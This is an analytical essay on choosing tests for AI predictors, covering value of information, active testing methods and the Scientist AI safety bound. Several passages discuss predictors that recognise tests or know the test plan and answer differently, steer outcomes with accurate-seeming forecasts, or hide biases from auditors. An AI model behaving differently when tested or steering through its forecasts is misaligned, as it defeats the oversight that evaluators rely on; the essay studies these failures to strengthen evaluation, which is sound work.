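The test's whole value of 2.5 comes from the chance of a pass, because after an alarm the tester does what they would have done anyway. Raiffa and Schlaifer assign zero value to any result that leaves the original choice unchanged. A test's value can't be negative, since the tester can ignore the result. Under a stronger theorem in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions*, waiting for a free experiment is strictly better than deciding now if the result might change the decision and waiting loses nothing.

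Running a test usually causes some loss, which has to be subtracted from the test's gain in the same unit as the other losses. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director considering a new drug. The director can measure the eventual choice by the number of patients cured, and the loss from a trial by its effect on the number cured among the patients in it. If running the test for distortion causes a loss of 0.5, its net gain is 2.0.

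No test of this predictor is worth more than the value of perfect information, which is 3.6. The test above leaves an avoidable loss of 1.1 (0.92 from missed distortion and 0.18 from false alarms), so further testing can't be worth more than that. These figures assume that the test detects 80% of distorted predictors, but a predictor that can anticipate its tests may lower that rate.

### Uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice

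The most uncertain flaw isn't always the one most worth testing for. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the predictor's answers about films are badly wrong. If they are, deploying the predictor would add a loss of 2, while withholding it would still have a loss of 4. Even if this flaw were certain, it wouldn't by itself justify withholding the predictor. Perfect information about it is therefore worth nothing, because no test result would change the choice.

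Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, ranks the two matters the other way round. It is about 0.47 bits for a 10% chance and 0.88 bits for a 30% chance. A test with 80% detection and 5% false alarms would remove an average of 0.21 bits of uncertainty about distortion and 0.43 bits about films, even though the film test has no value for this decision.

Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, use a broader measure that takes the decision into account. They study Bayesian optimisation, in which a researcher looks for the best input to a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the design of a new material. Their decision-theoretic entropy is the expected loss of the best available action:

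H = minₐ E[ℓ(θ, a)]

For the choice about distortion, the test reduces H from 4 to an average of 1.5. Neiswanger and colleagues choose the query expected to reduce H the most, so they rank queries by the value of sample information. Shannon entropy is the special case where the action is to report a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Testing whatever is most uncertain is therefore reasonable for someone who will be scored by that loss, but not for someone deciding whether to deploy a predictor.

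The value of a test also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. With losses of 50 and 4, the tester should withhold the predictor when the chance of distortion is above 8%. An alarm from the test above multiplies the odds of distortion by 16, and a pass multiplies them by about 0.21. If the initial chance is below about 0.5%, even an alarm leaves it under 8%, so the tester deploys whatever the result. If it is above about 29%, even a pass leaves it over 8%, so the tester withholds whatever the result. The test has value only between these limits. A tester who starts at 50% would therefore need a test whose pass lowers the odds further.

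### Why tests can't be ranked one at a time

The simplest way to choose tests within a budget is to value each one separately and run those with the highest values. But a test can be worthless alone and useful with others. Suppose the chance of distortion is again 10% and withholding the predictor has a loss of 4, but deploying a distorted predictor has a loss of 30. Deploying has an expected loss of 3, so the tester deploys. A weak test raises an alarm for 50% of distorted predictors and 40% of undistorted ones.

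After one alarm, the chance of distortion is 0.05 / 0.41 = 12.2%, and deploying has an expected loss of 3.66. This is still less than the loss of 4 from withholding, so one test alone is worth nothing. But if two such independent tests both raise an alarm, the chance rises to 0.025 / 0.169 = 14.8%, and deploying has an expected loss of 4.44. The tester should then withhold the predictor, which reduces the expected loss by 0.44. Both tests raise an alarm 16.9% of the time, so together they are worth about 0.07.

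| Number of independent weak tests | Value together | Net gain if each costs 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.047 |

A tester who assessed the tests one at a time would never run the first. A tester who tried increasingly large batches and stopped when the net gain fell would choose two tests, although four are better. The query-selection rule from Neiswanger and colleagues has the same limitation, because it is optimal only when a single query remains.

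Linked queries can depend on each other in this way too. Suppose a predictor gives some laboratory steps a 0.1 chance of working and gives harm a probability of 0.2 if they work, with no harm otherwise. The tester thinks each figure has an independent 10% chance of being half the correct value. The averages are then 0.11 and 0.22, which put the probability of harm at about 0.024, so the guardrail should release the steps. If the tester checks only one figure and finds that it should be doubled, the probability of harm is 0.044. This is still below the threshold of 0.05, so either check alone is worth nothing. If both figures should be doubled, the probability is 0.08, and blocking saves 0.6. This happens 1% of the time, so the two checks together are worth 0.006 per request, or 60 over 10,000 requests that depend on the same two figures.

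Tests can also be worth less together than their separate values suggest. In the earlier example, the good test and a second, independent test of the same quality are each worth 2.5 alone. These values sum to 5, which is more than the 3.6 that perfect information is worth. Together, the two tests are worth about 3.07, so the second adds only 0.57. A repeat of the first test that always gives the same result would add nothing. A list ranked by separate values could therefore fill up with near copies of one good test.

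Neiswanger and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a researcher may propose several designs and is rewarded for the best. The second proposal should be promising and unlikely to fail in the same circumstances as the first, so it need not be the second most promising design.

Checking every combination of tests soon becomes impossible, as it does with queries. A tester can instead assemble a few sensible batches and calculate the value of each as if it were a single experiment. Raiffa and Schlaifer compare samples of different sizes this way. With weak tests at 0.03 each and a value of perfect information of 2.6, their spending limit also rules out batches of more than 86 tests. But the tester will miss any useful combination that isn't in one of the batches.

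### Active testing

These calculations need detection and false alarm rates, which testers may not know. If they can obtain outcomes, they can instead estimate the predictor's average loss over a pool of queries and deploy the predictor if that loss is low enough. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for estimating this loss with fewer outcomes, for cases where each one might take an expert weeks of laboratory work.

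The method draws queries at random, but gives a higher probability to those with a larger expected loss. Ideally, each query's probability would be proportional to its true loss. One outcome would then be enough to find the average loss exactly, because dividing the observed loss by the query's probability would give the pool's total loss, whichever query was drawn. Nobody knows the true losses in advance, so the method estimates them with a surrogate, a second model that also predicts the outcomes.

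For a yes-or-no question, suppose the predictor gives a probability of p and the surrogate gives s. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the expected loss is

−s × log p − (1 − s) × log(1 − p)

The predictor's expected log loss, calculated using the surrogate's probabilities, is about 1.39 if the predictor gives harm a probability of 0.01 and the surrogate gives it 0.30. It is 0.69 if both give 0.5, and 0.06 if both give 0.01. The method therefore favours queries where the two models' probabilities differ, and then queries where both probabilities are near 0.5.

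Kossen and colleagues tried active testing on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, two of the simpler image collections, it needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for an equally precise estimate. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, it needed about half as many.

A more precise estimate doesn't always help the tester decide. If the tester will deploy any predictor with an average loss below 0.10, and the current estimate is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, halving the standard error will almost never change the choice. It matters much more if the estimate is 0.09 with a standard error of 0.02. Replacing the logarithmic loss with the guardrail's own loss table makes active testing more relevant to the decision, but the tester still has to work out whether the added precision justifies more testing.

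### Correcting for uneven selection

Testing difficult queries more often makes the predictor look worse than it is. Suppose a pool has 1,000 queries. The average loss is 0.5 on the 100 queries close to the guardrail's threshold and 0.02 on the other 900, so the average over the pool is (50 + 18) / 1,000 = 0.068. If half of the tests fall in each group, the plain average of the results will be about 0.26.

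Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each result by 1/(N × q), where N is the size of the pool and q is the query's chance of selection on each draw. Each query near the threshold has a q of 0.5/100 and so a weight of 0.2, while each of the others has a q of 0.5/900 and a weight of 1.8. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.02 = 0.068, which is the correct value.

This simple weight assumes that a query can come up more than once. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived a version for testers who never repeat a query. If they run M tests in all, the result of test number m gets the weight

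vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1 )

where qₘ is the probability with which they chose that query from those remaining. With a single test, this equals the simple weight. If every remaining query is equally likely, or if the testers eventually cover the whole pool, every weight is 1. The resulting estimate, called LURE, is right on average however the testers set the probabilities, provided that every remaining query has some chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) notes that when losses can't be negative, its variance under the ideal probabilities is strictly lower than that of random sampling.

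The proviso matters a great deal when testers choose only the queries that seem most important. If a query can never be selected, its weight would require dividing by zero, and no other result can take its place. Farquhar and colleagues show that the expected estimate then falls short of the true average by

(1/N) × the total loss on the excluded queries

In the example, if the tester never selects the 900 other queries, the expected estimate is 0.050 instead of 0.068. That error is modest, but it could be far larger without anyone noticing. If the average loss on those 900 queries rose from 0.02 to 0.5, the true overall average would be 0.5, but the expected estimate would still be 0.050.

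Farquhar and colleagues suggest fixing this by choosing at random from the whole pool a fixed share of the time and following the ranking otherwise. If that share is 10%, each of the 900 queries has a selection probability of 0.0001 and a weight of 10, and the estimate is again right on average. Kossen and colleagues likewise gave every query a minimum probability of selection.

An estimate that is right on average can still miss a rare failure in any one round of testing. Suppose two of the 900 queries each have a loss of 10. They contribute 0.02 to the pool's average loss, but 100 tests with these probabilities have only about a 2% chance of selecting either. When one is selected, it adds 10 × 10 / 100 = 1 to the estimate, fifty times the pair's true contribution. A small minimum probability therefore removes the bias but gives little protection against rare errors with large losses.

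### Active testing for language models

The original method retrained the surrogate as outcomes arrived, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the compute needed in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it, used a surrogate smaller than the model under test, and in some trials chose the queries without first running that model on the pool.

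On four text classification tasks, surrogates from the Llama 2 family reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a model ten times larger. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, active testing still helped in most cases but not in the hardest setting.

Berrada and colleagues resampled the weighted results of a single test run to gauge the likely error in its estimate. Their nominal 95% intervals for that error contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee, because each choice of query can depend on earlier results.

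Active testing with the 70-billion-parameter surrogate did poorly on a collection of film reviews because of wrong labels. Of 45 reviews on which the tested model had a very high loss, 75% were mislabeled. Removing high-loss reviews from the pool fixed the problem. A method that searches for large errors will also find mistakes in the recorded outcomes, so testers should check surprising results before blaming the predictor.

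Weighting can fail when models write out their reasoning instead of choosing a label directly. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither of two versions of LURE beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks of this kind. The paper attributes this to the weights. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model, the question has a low chance of selection and a large weight. If it is selected, its result can dominate the estimate.

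Their alternative divides the pool into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers vary across ten attempts at the same question. It samples evenly within each group and weights each group's average loss by its share of the pool. In theory, the best number of tests for a group is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its losses, a rule called Neyman allocation. For example, if losses have a standard deviation of 0.1 on 900 routine queries and 0.5 on 100 critical ones, the products are 90 and 50. Out of 70 tests, 45 should go to the routine queries and 25 to the critical ones. Allocation by size alone would give the critical group only 7.

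Liu and colleagues can't observe those standard deviations in advance, so they estimate them from how often the surrogate repeats its most common answer. They also add a constant of 0.75 and give every group at least one test. With 70 labels, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, and on average it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision.

The constant keeps the allocation fairly even. The estimated standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so apart from rounding, the method never tests one group at more than 1.25 / 0.75 ≈ 1.7 times the rate of another. The gains therefore came from concentrating the tests only mildly, and are weak evidence of what would happen if a tester used nearly the whole budget on a few critical queries.

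*Generative Active Testing* (2026) keeps LURE but changes the task, turning each generated answer into a classification problem that a surrogate can assess. *ProEval* (2026) aims both to estimate average performance and to find failures, which can call for different tests. Somebody looking for failures may want to return to a topic where the last three tests found failures, but estimating the average also requires tests on topics that seem safe.

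### The cost of ranking

Calculating which test to run takes work that could go into running tests. If the work of calculating one test's value is worth 0.03, ranking 100 tests takes work worth 3, which is more than the 2.5 that the good test for distortion is worth. Raiffa and Schlaifer accept that a decision maker will first use judgement to pick a few reasonable options, and recommend formal calculation only where the decision maker expects it to be worth the effort.

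Researchers who study active testing usually have an easier problem. As *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) observes, they typically assume that labeling takes the most resources and ignore everything else. This is reasonable if each label takes an expert several hours, but coherence tests don't use labels. They mainly use computation, and a ranking that requires all the linked answers uses as much of it as the tests themselves. For example, once a tester has the probabilities of A, B and "A and B", they can already tell whether the conjunction test fails.

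Ranking with only some of the answers takes fewer questions. A tester could ask about each of 1,000 statements once, keep the pairs in which at least one answer is close to a threshold, and ask about "A and B" only for those. If the answers for 20 statements are close to a threshold, 19,790 of the 499,500 pairs remain, about 4%. The tester should also choose some of the other 96% at random, because otherwise none of them would be tested.

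### Ranking with the predictor's own probabilities

A ranking that uses the predictor's answers also relies on what the tester is trying to check. Suppose releasing a harmful answer incurs a loss of 20 and withholding any answer incurs a loss of 1, so the guardrail releases an answer when the predicted probability of harm is below 0.05. If the predictor gives 0.01 when the correct probability is 0.30, the guardrail releases the answer, for an expected loss of 6 instead of 1. For a probability p below the threshold, learning in advance whether harm would follow is worth 19p, because the guardrail could withhold a harmful answer and lose 1 instead of 20. The predictor's figure of 0.01 therefore gives this query a value of only 0.19. A query that the predictor correctly gives 0.04 has a value of 0.76 and ranks higher, although the guardrail already handles it correctly.

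The same problem arises in active testing if the predictor serves as its own surrogate, because the two can then never disagree. The expected loss on the wrong answer is 1.39 with a surrogate that gives harm a probability of 0.30, but 0.06 when the predictor is its own surrogate. The tester therefore becomes about 25 times less likely to choose that answer relative to other queries. This ranking is most likely to miss confident errors.

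Kossen and colleagues saw this happen. When they ranked images by the uncertainty of the neural network being tested, which was trained on only 250 images, the estimate was worse than with random sampling. In a larger experiment on CIFAR-100, this ranking underestimated the loss on some images by orders of magnitude because the network was confidently wrong about them. A group of separately trained networks caught most of those mistakes. In the 250-image experiment, the best surrogate was a random forest, a simpler model that needs less compute and makes different errors from a neural network.

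A surrogate can help even if the tester doesn't trust it much. If the tester sees a 10% chance that the surrogate's 0.30 is right and a 90% chance that the predictor's 0.01 is right, the weighted average is 0.039. The value of learning the outcome then rises from 0.19 to 0.74, nearly the value for the query at 0.04.

The tester can also leave the predictor's answers out of the ranking. Berrada and colleagues did this to save computation, choosing queries by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, and the estimates remained good. This keeps the suspect predictor from influencing the ranking, but the tester can't look for disagreements between it and the surrogate. The ranking can also draw on past results from other models. For its comparisons, *ProEval* trained simple surrogates on the evaluation results of 11 models and used them to set the selection probabilities.

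None of these remedies helps with an error that the predictor and the surrogate share. If both learned from data with no record of a certain poison, both may give it a low probability of harm, and a question about it will rank low in any list based on their answers. The tester may still ask that question if some queries are chosen at random, or if an expert who knows about the poison adds it to the list.

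## How much weight safety questions get in the Scientist AI argument

Questions that testers leave out pose less risk if training has already made the predictor accurate about harm. But training adjusts the predictor to reduce its average loss over the training queries, and rare kinds of query hardly affect that average. In their 2026 safety argument for the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give queries about harm at least a set share of the weight.

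### The coverage requirement

Let π be the distribution from which training draws its queries, and let L(Q; x, y) be the loss of predictor Q on one query. The training loss is the average

J(Q) = E[L(Q; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from π

The designers name a harmful event H and collect the safety-relevant queries in a set S. S contains the guardrail's own questions about H and every query whose answer, if released, could change the probability of H compared with a refusal. The coverage requirement is π(S) ≥ τ, where τ is a minimum share, above zero, that the designers choose.

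Mistakes on harm questions raise the average loss in proportion to those questions' share of training queries. Suppose the predictor answers a tenth of harm questions wrongly, at a loss of 1 each. If harm questions make up one in a million training queries, these mistakes raise the average loss by 0.000001 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.0000001. If they make up 1%, the same error rate raises it by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001, which is 10,000 times as much.

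Because no loss is negative, the average loss on harm questions can't exceed the overall average loss divided by their share of all questions. If the overall average is 0.0001 and harm questions make up 1% of the total, their average loss is at most 0.01. If they make up one in a million, it could be as high as 100. A predictor could then look almost perfect overall and still be badly wrong about every harm.

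A loss of 1 represents a large error. Bengio and colleagues don't prescribe a particular loss, but suppose it is the expected logarithmic loss of the answer minus that of the correct probability. Answering 0.005 when 0.30 is correct then has a loss of about 0.98, while answering 0.008 when 0.012 is correct has a loss of only 0.0009. With a threshold of 0.01, either error would allow an action that should be blocked. If harm questions have a 1% share of the average loss, making the smaller error on a tenth of them adds less than 0.000001 to that average. The requirement therefore gives a strong training signal to correct large underestimates of harm, but only a weak one to correct small errors near the threshold.

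The coverage requirement concerns how much weight questions get in training, and it can be met without a held-out test. Such a test uses questions kept out of training to estimate how well the predictor answers new ones. Training can give 1% of its weight to harm questions without any being set aside for testing, and a predictor that does well on the questions it trained on may still do badly on others.

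### Weighting questions without weighting answers

The coverage requirement changes how often safety questions appear in training, not the weight on each answer. The difference matters because the Scientist AI is supposed to have no preferences about outcomes. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of the design, says that a classifier does have a preference if its designers artificially double the weight on one class. Suppose the correct probability of harm is 1%. If the question appears 10,000 times as often in training, the answer with the lowest loss is still 1%. If each case of harm instead counts twice, the best answer becomes 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.99), or about 2%.

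A predictor could also acquire preferences through feedback, so developers must not reward or select it for the effects of its released answers. Bengio and colleagues call training that follows this rule "consequence-invariant." The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, and developers can add observed consequences to the data for a later training run.

Accuracy alone wouldn't rule out steering, because some forecasts come true when people act on them. In the 2026 paper's random walk example, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. It moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every announcement in this range is accurate. A predictor could keep the marker near +10 without making a wrong forecast by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is below +10 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

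Swapping left and right turns each possible future into another with the same past and the same prior probability. Formally, a predictor is consequence-invariant if such swaps don't change its answers, so if it pulls right at −5, it must pull left equally strongly at +5. Steering towards +10 violates this condition because it pulls right at both points. Steering towards 0 satisfies it, so the condition doesn't protect against goals that such swaps leave unchanged.

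A half-trained predictor will have lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require the training process to treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. They acknowledge that this is hard to verify from behaviour and that they haven't analysed how many useful symmetries the query language can express.

The distribution of training queries must have the same symmetries, which can limit the share of queries about a narrowly defined harm. Suppose a fair draw will give a task to one of 100 identical servers, and H is a failure caused by giving the task to server 7. The queries must then cover each server equally often, so those about server 7 can make up at most 1% of the total. Designers could avoid this limit by defining H as a failure of whichever server gets the task.

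### The safety bound

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail, rather than refusing every query, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A, the limit designers set on added risk. These log-odds come from the exact Bayesian posterior. If gaps in the data make that posterior underestimate harm, a predictor may count as safe and still cause harm.

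The bound takes four steps:

1. Divide the range of training losses into narrow bands of equal width, so that all predictors in a band have about the same average loss.
2. For each band, find the fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks whose loss falls in it. Let R be the largest of these fractions.
3. Let C be an enrichment factor, meaning that training never multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band by more than C.
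4. At every stage of training, the dangerous fraction in each band is then at most C × R. Averaging over the bands where the predictor might be gives the same limit:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The following figures are invented, with C = 50:

| Loss band | Dangerous at random start, per billion | Limit after training, per billion | Chance that the trained predictor is in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 1 | 50 | 70% |
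| 0.01 to 0.02 | 4 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 2 | 100 | 10% |

Here R is 4 per billion, so the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 200 per billion. An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a tighter limit by using each band's own figures, which in this example is 35 + 40 + 10 = 85 per billion.

Training is supposed to move predictors from high loss to low loss, and this movement doesn't count as enrichment. C covers only changes in the mix of predictors with similar losses. Loss bands therefore help only if the loss reflects errors about harm. Suppose the bands are 0.0001 wide and one question in a million is about harm. A predictor that gets a tenth of the harm questions wrong will usually be in the same band as one that gets them all right. If 1% of questions are about harm, the two are ten bands apart.

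The theorem requires C to be finite, but the bound is useful only if C × R is small. If C were a billion in the example, the bound would be 4, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once the reader accepts the limit on enrichment. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, criticises the harm bound in their 2024 paper on similar grounds. That bound requires an adequate world model, and the post argues that nobody can ensure this without already having what the guarantee was meant to provide. The wider Scientist AI proposal has the same problem, according to the post.

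### Why harm should require many errors

Bengio and colleagues consider harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. They expect such a harm to require either many wrong judgments by the guardrail or very large errors. One of their examples is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming healthy users would probably take a long period of gradual influence, with the guardrail wrongly passing many messages. If it took 100 critical messages to harm each of 100 users, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 wrong judgments.

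If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 of them is 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000. The paper calls this calculation an "unstructured independence heuristic" and the 1% illustrative. The theorem doesn't assume independence.

Bengio's 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out) gave an earlier version of this argument using the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability of about 10^−200. Predictors that pursue a difficult goal should be similarly rare.

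The appendix to the 2026 paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a d-dimensional space, with roughly one dimension for each possible query. If m of these dimensions matter for H and all directions are equally likely, the harmful share of the total squared error averages m/d, and a much larger share is extremely unlikely. With a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter, the average is 1%, and the chance of reaching 2% is at most about 10^−850.

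The full version allows for less convenient conditions. In each band, it limits the dangerous fraction after training to

exp(K + K₀ + log N − d × Ψ)

K measures how well the features that guide training, such as gradients, happen to single out dangerous predictors. K₀ measures how much the random starting point favours them, and N is the number of error patterns that would lead to harm. The last term, d × Ψ, measures how rare each pattern is. In the example with a million dimensions it is about 1,957, so the argument works in that case only if the other three terms add up to much less than that.

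Some critics distrust any argument that starts by counting possibilities. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to the creationist claim that random search could never have found working proteins because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins function. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who reject a counting argument for the opposite conclusion, that AI systems are likely to scheme.

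The creationist argument fails because evolution isn't random search. Natural selection favours small improvements, and training is also a selection process. Bengio and colleagues accept that rarity alone isn't enough, which is why the bound includes C. They argue that a search can reliably find something rare only if it gets a signal of how close it is, and that consequence-invariant training doesn't provide that signal. The comparison with evolution therefore applies only if ordinary training signals, such as data fit, can lead to dangerous predictors by accident.

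### One bias behind many errors

The 10,000 judgments in the chatbot example come from the same network, so a single bias could distort them all. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without a release, so a bias that lowers both by the same amount would have no effect, but one that shrinks the difference between them is more dangerous.

Suppose the guardrail again withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of harm, a rise of 0.69 in log-odds. Suppose also that the predictor has learned to underestimate the influence of released answers, halving every effect on the log-odds. An answer that would triple the odds should raise the log-odds by 1.10, but the predictor's estimates differ by only 0.55, so the guardrail releases it. The guardrail also wrongly releases every other answer that would multiply the odds by at least two but less than four. If one predictor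 in a hundred has this bias and all 10,000 messages fall in that range, the chance of making all 10,000 errors is at least one in a hundred, so the figure of 10^−20,000 does not apply.

Bengio and colleagues concede a more general version of this problem, writing that d × Ψ can collapse if harmful errors line up with flat directions that contain many of the band's predictors. A direction is flat if moving a predictor's answers along it hardly changes the loss.

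Giving harm questions too little weight is one way to create flat directions. Suppose the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors on 990,000 ordinary questions and 10,000 harm questions. With equal weights, harm questions account for about 1% of a typical predictor's unweighted squared error. If each harm question has a ten-thousandth of the weight of an ordinary one, harm questions account for about 99% of that error, because large errors on them add little to the loss. The coverage requirement helps with this cause, but a network's structure could also create flat directions.

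One reply in the Scientist AI argument is that broad errors show up in the loss. A predictor with many such errors belongs in a higher band, farther from the posterior, and training directly pushes against those errors. The strength of that push depends on how much the errors add to the loss. Suppose H has a 1% chance if the guardrail withholds an answer, and releasing the answer triples the odds, raising the chance to 2.9%. The predictor that halves effects gives 1.7%, which adds about 0.0036 to the logarithmic loss. If 1% of queries were safety-relevant and every one of them had an error of this size, the average loss would rise by only 0.000036. Training might correct an error that small, but the theorem doesn't establish that it will.

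Another suggestion is to start the network with log-odds near zero, so that its first estimates of the probability of harm are near 50%, far from a dangerously low value. This helps a guardrail that applies a threshold to the probability of harm. It helps less with the guardrail in the theorem, which checks how much releasing an answer increases the risk. If the predictor gives 50% with and without a release, it shows no increase, and the guardrail releases the answer. However, an untrained network's answers would be too uninformative to help anyone do much damage.

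A third reply is that the Explainer has to put the intermediate statements it proposes into words. Bengio and colleagues argue that a strategy hidden in the network would either appear in those explanations, where auditors could find it, or produce a pattern of errors that adds to the loss. But a bias that halves effects isn't a strategy, and it may leave nothing for an auditor to recognise.

### How many questions can affect harm

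S includes any query whose released answer could change the probability of H, however slightly, so even a question about a film award could qualify. If the harm is defined broadly, half of all training queries might belong to S. A requirement that S make up at least 1% of training queries would then be met without any change to training, while the guardrail's direct questions about harm could still be one in a million. Designers could prevent this by setting a separate minimum share for the guardrail's questions.

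Dilution can also happen within S's share. Suppose S contains a million equally weighted queries with a combined share of 1%, and a harmful plan depends on errors in 1,000 of them. If each error has a loss of 1, together they add 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 to the average loss, a hundredth of the 0.001 in the earlier example.

A large set of judgments also offers more ways to cause harm. The chatbot calculation fixes in advance which 10,000 judgments have to be wrong. If any 10,000 errors among a million judgments were enough to cause harm, a predictor that errs independently on 1% of them would make about that many by chance. There are more than 10^24,000 ways to choose 10,000 judgments from a million, which more than offsets the 10^−20,000 probability that all the judgments in any one choice are wrong.

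Bengio and colleagues respond that scattered errors rarely add up to a plan, because only a few combinations of errors, in the right places and the right direction, would sustain the same harmful course of action. They expect log N to grow with m, the number of errors that must occur together, rather than with the far larger number of possible queries. This is plausible for a scheme to disable human oversight, which has to pass many related checks. It is less convincing for harms that build up from unrelated mistakes, since each mistake adds to the harm whether or not it fits with the others.

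### Attempts to refute the bound

Bengio and colleagues propose searching for counterexamples by training many predictors from independent random starting points, grouping them into narrow bands of loss, and looking for dangerous ones in each band, especially the bands where trained predictors cluster. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R is small for that harm, but finding none would not confirm it. If 300 training runs produced no dangerous predictor, and researchers could recognise every dangerous one, they could be 95% confident that training produces one less than 1% of the time. This is useful evidence, but 1% is still far above the tiny fractions in the theoretical examples.

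Measuring R itself is harder, because random networks almost never have the low loss of a trained one. The paper suggests using methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states have a given energy, or adding noise to gradient descent so that it samples many networks with similar losses. To estimate C, researchers could compare networks with nearly equal losses. C may be large if gradients or other training signals predict which of these networks are dangerous.

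Nobody has yet proved that R is small for a specific harmful event, and neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues also leave open exactly how their ban on feedback from consequences relates to the formal symmetry. They offer a simpler result, which doesn't depend on C, that the system becomes safe in the limit if the predictor approaches the exact posterior and that posterior is safe behind the guardrail. This doesn't show that a predictor is safe if its training stops earlier.

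Even the exact posterior might not be safe behind the guardrail, because the guardrail checks each release separately. If each of ten releases nearly doubles the odds of harm and their effects add up in log-odds, together they multiply the odds by nearly 1,024. A 1% risk would become about 91%, even though every release passed. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat safety over a series of releases as a separate assumption, which designers must check for each deployment. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases.

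LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The paper also leaves out deployments where several predictors interact, and cases where someone has manipulated the prior or the data so that even an honest posterior leads to harm.

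## What a concentrated test pattern reveals

Ranking tests by their value, or weighting them by the decisions they can change, puts most of them on queries near a threshold and few anywhere else. The results on those queries can then stop being a guide to the rest, through any of three channels:

- **Feedback:** developers use test results to retrain the predictor or to choose between versions of it, so errors survive only where nobody tests.
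- **Recognition:** the predictor picks up from a question's content or form that it is probably a test, and answers it differently.
- **A known plan:** testers publish the list of questions, or the predictor infers it from its training data, and it answers listed questions differently from others.

Feedback can distort a predictor even if it has no information about tests. Whether the predictor can recognize a test or knows the test plan matters only if it responds to being tested.

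### Training queries and held-out tests

Giving harm questions more weight in training should make the predictor more accurate about harm, because training adjusts the network in response to each error. Held-out tests don't adjust the network, so adding more of them on harm questions only gives a more precise estimate of its current accuracy.

This distinction no longer holds once developers act on the results. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a predictor, tests them on chemistry questions and keeps the best. Across versions, the error rates on chemistry and software each average 10%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The two rates are independent. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean, so the chosen version gets about 6.3% of chemistry questions wrong. It still gets about 10% of software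 questions wrong, because the company didn't select against those errors.

The improvement on chemistry may also be due to chance. If every version has a true error rate of 10% and the company tests each on 200 questions, the best one will appear to have an error rate of about 6%. Testing on new chemistry questions would correct the estimate but would provide no information about software.

Repeated repairs further concentrate the remaining errors in the kinds of question that testers don't cover. Suppose a predictor gives 1,000 wrong answers, 600 of them to kinds of question that testers cover. If several rounds of testing and retraining remove 90% of those 600 and don't affect the other 400, 460 wrong answers remain. The total has fallen by about half, while the number that tests can find has fallen from 600 to 60. About 87% of the remaining errors are now on kinds of question that testers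 don't cover.

Schools in Chicago responded to a pass mark in a similar way. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US law of 2001, judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a set standard. In *Left Behind by Design*, Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) compared pupils' scores under the new rules with the scores expected of similar pupils before them. Pupils in the middle of the range gained in reading and mathematics. The lowest-scoring pupils did not, and the evidence for the highest-scoring ones was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach's explanation is that the choice of pass mark affects how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

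The exams in Chicago covered weak pupils too, but helping a pupil far below the pass mark was unlikely to improve the school's rating. The weighted coherence score described earlier could create the same incentive, because it excludes any error that doesn't move an answer across a threshold. If developers trained a predictor to lower that score with a threshold of 0.05, a harm probability of 0.30 that should be 0.60 could stay wrong indefinitely. The error would affect decisions if an operator raised the threshold to 0.40.

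### The case for targeting

Targeted tests might be safe even if a distorter knows the whole plan. If the tests cover everything that can change a listed decision, the distorter can only distort answers that don't affect those decisions.

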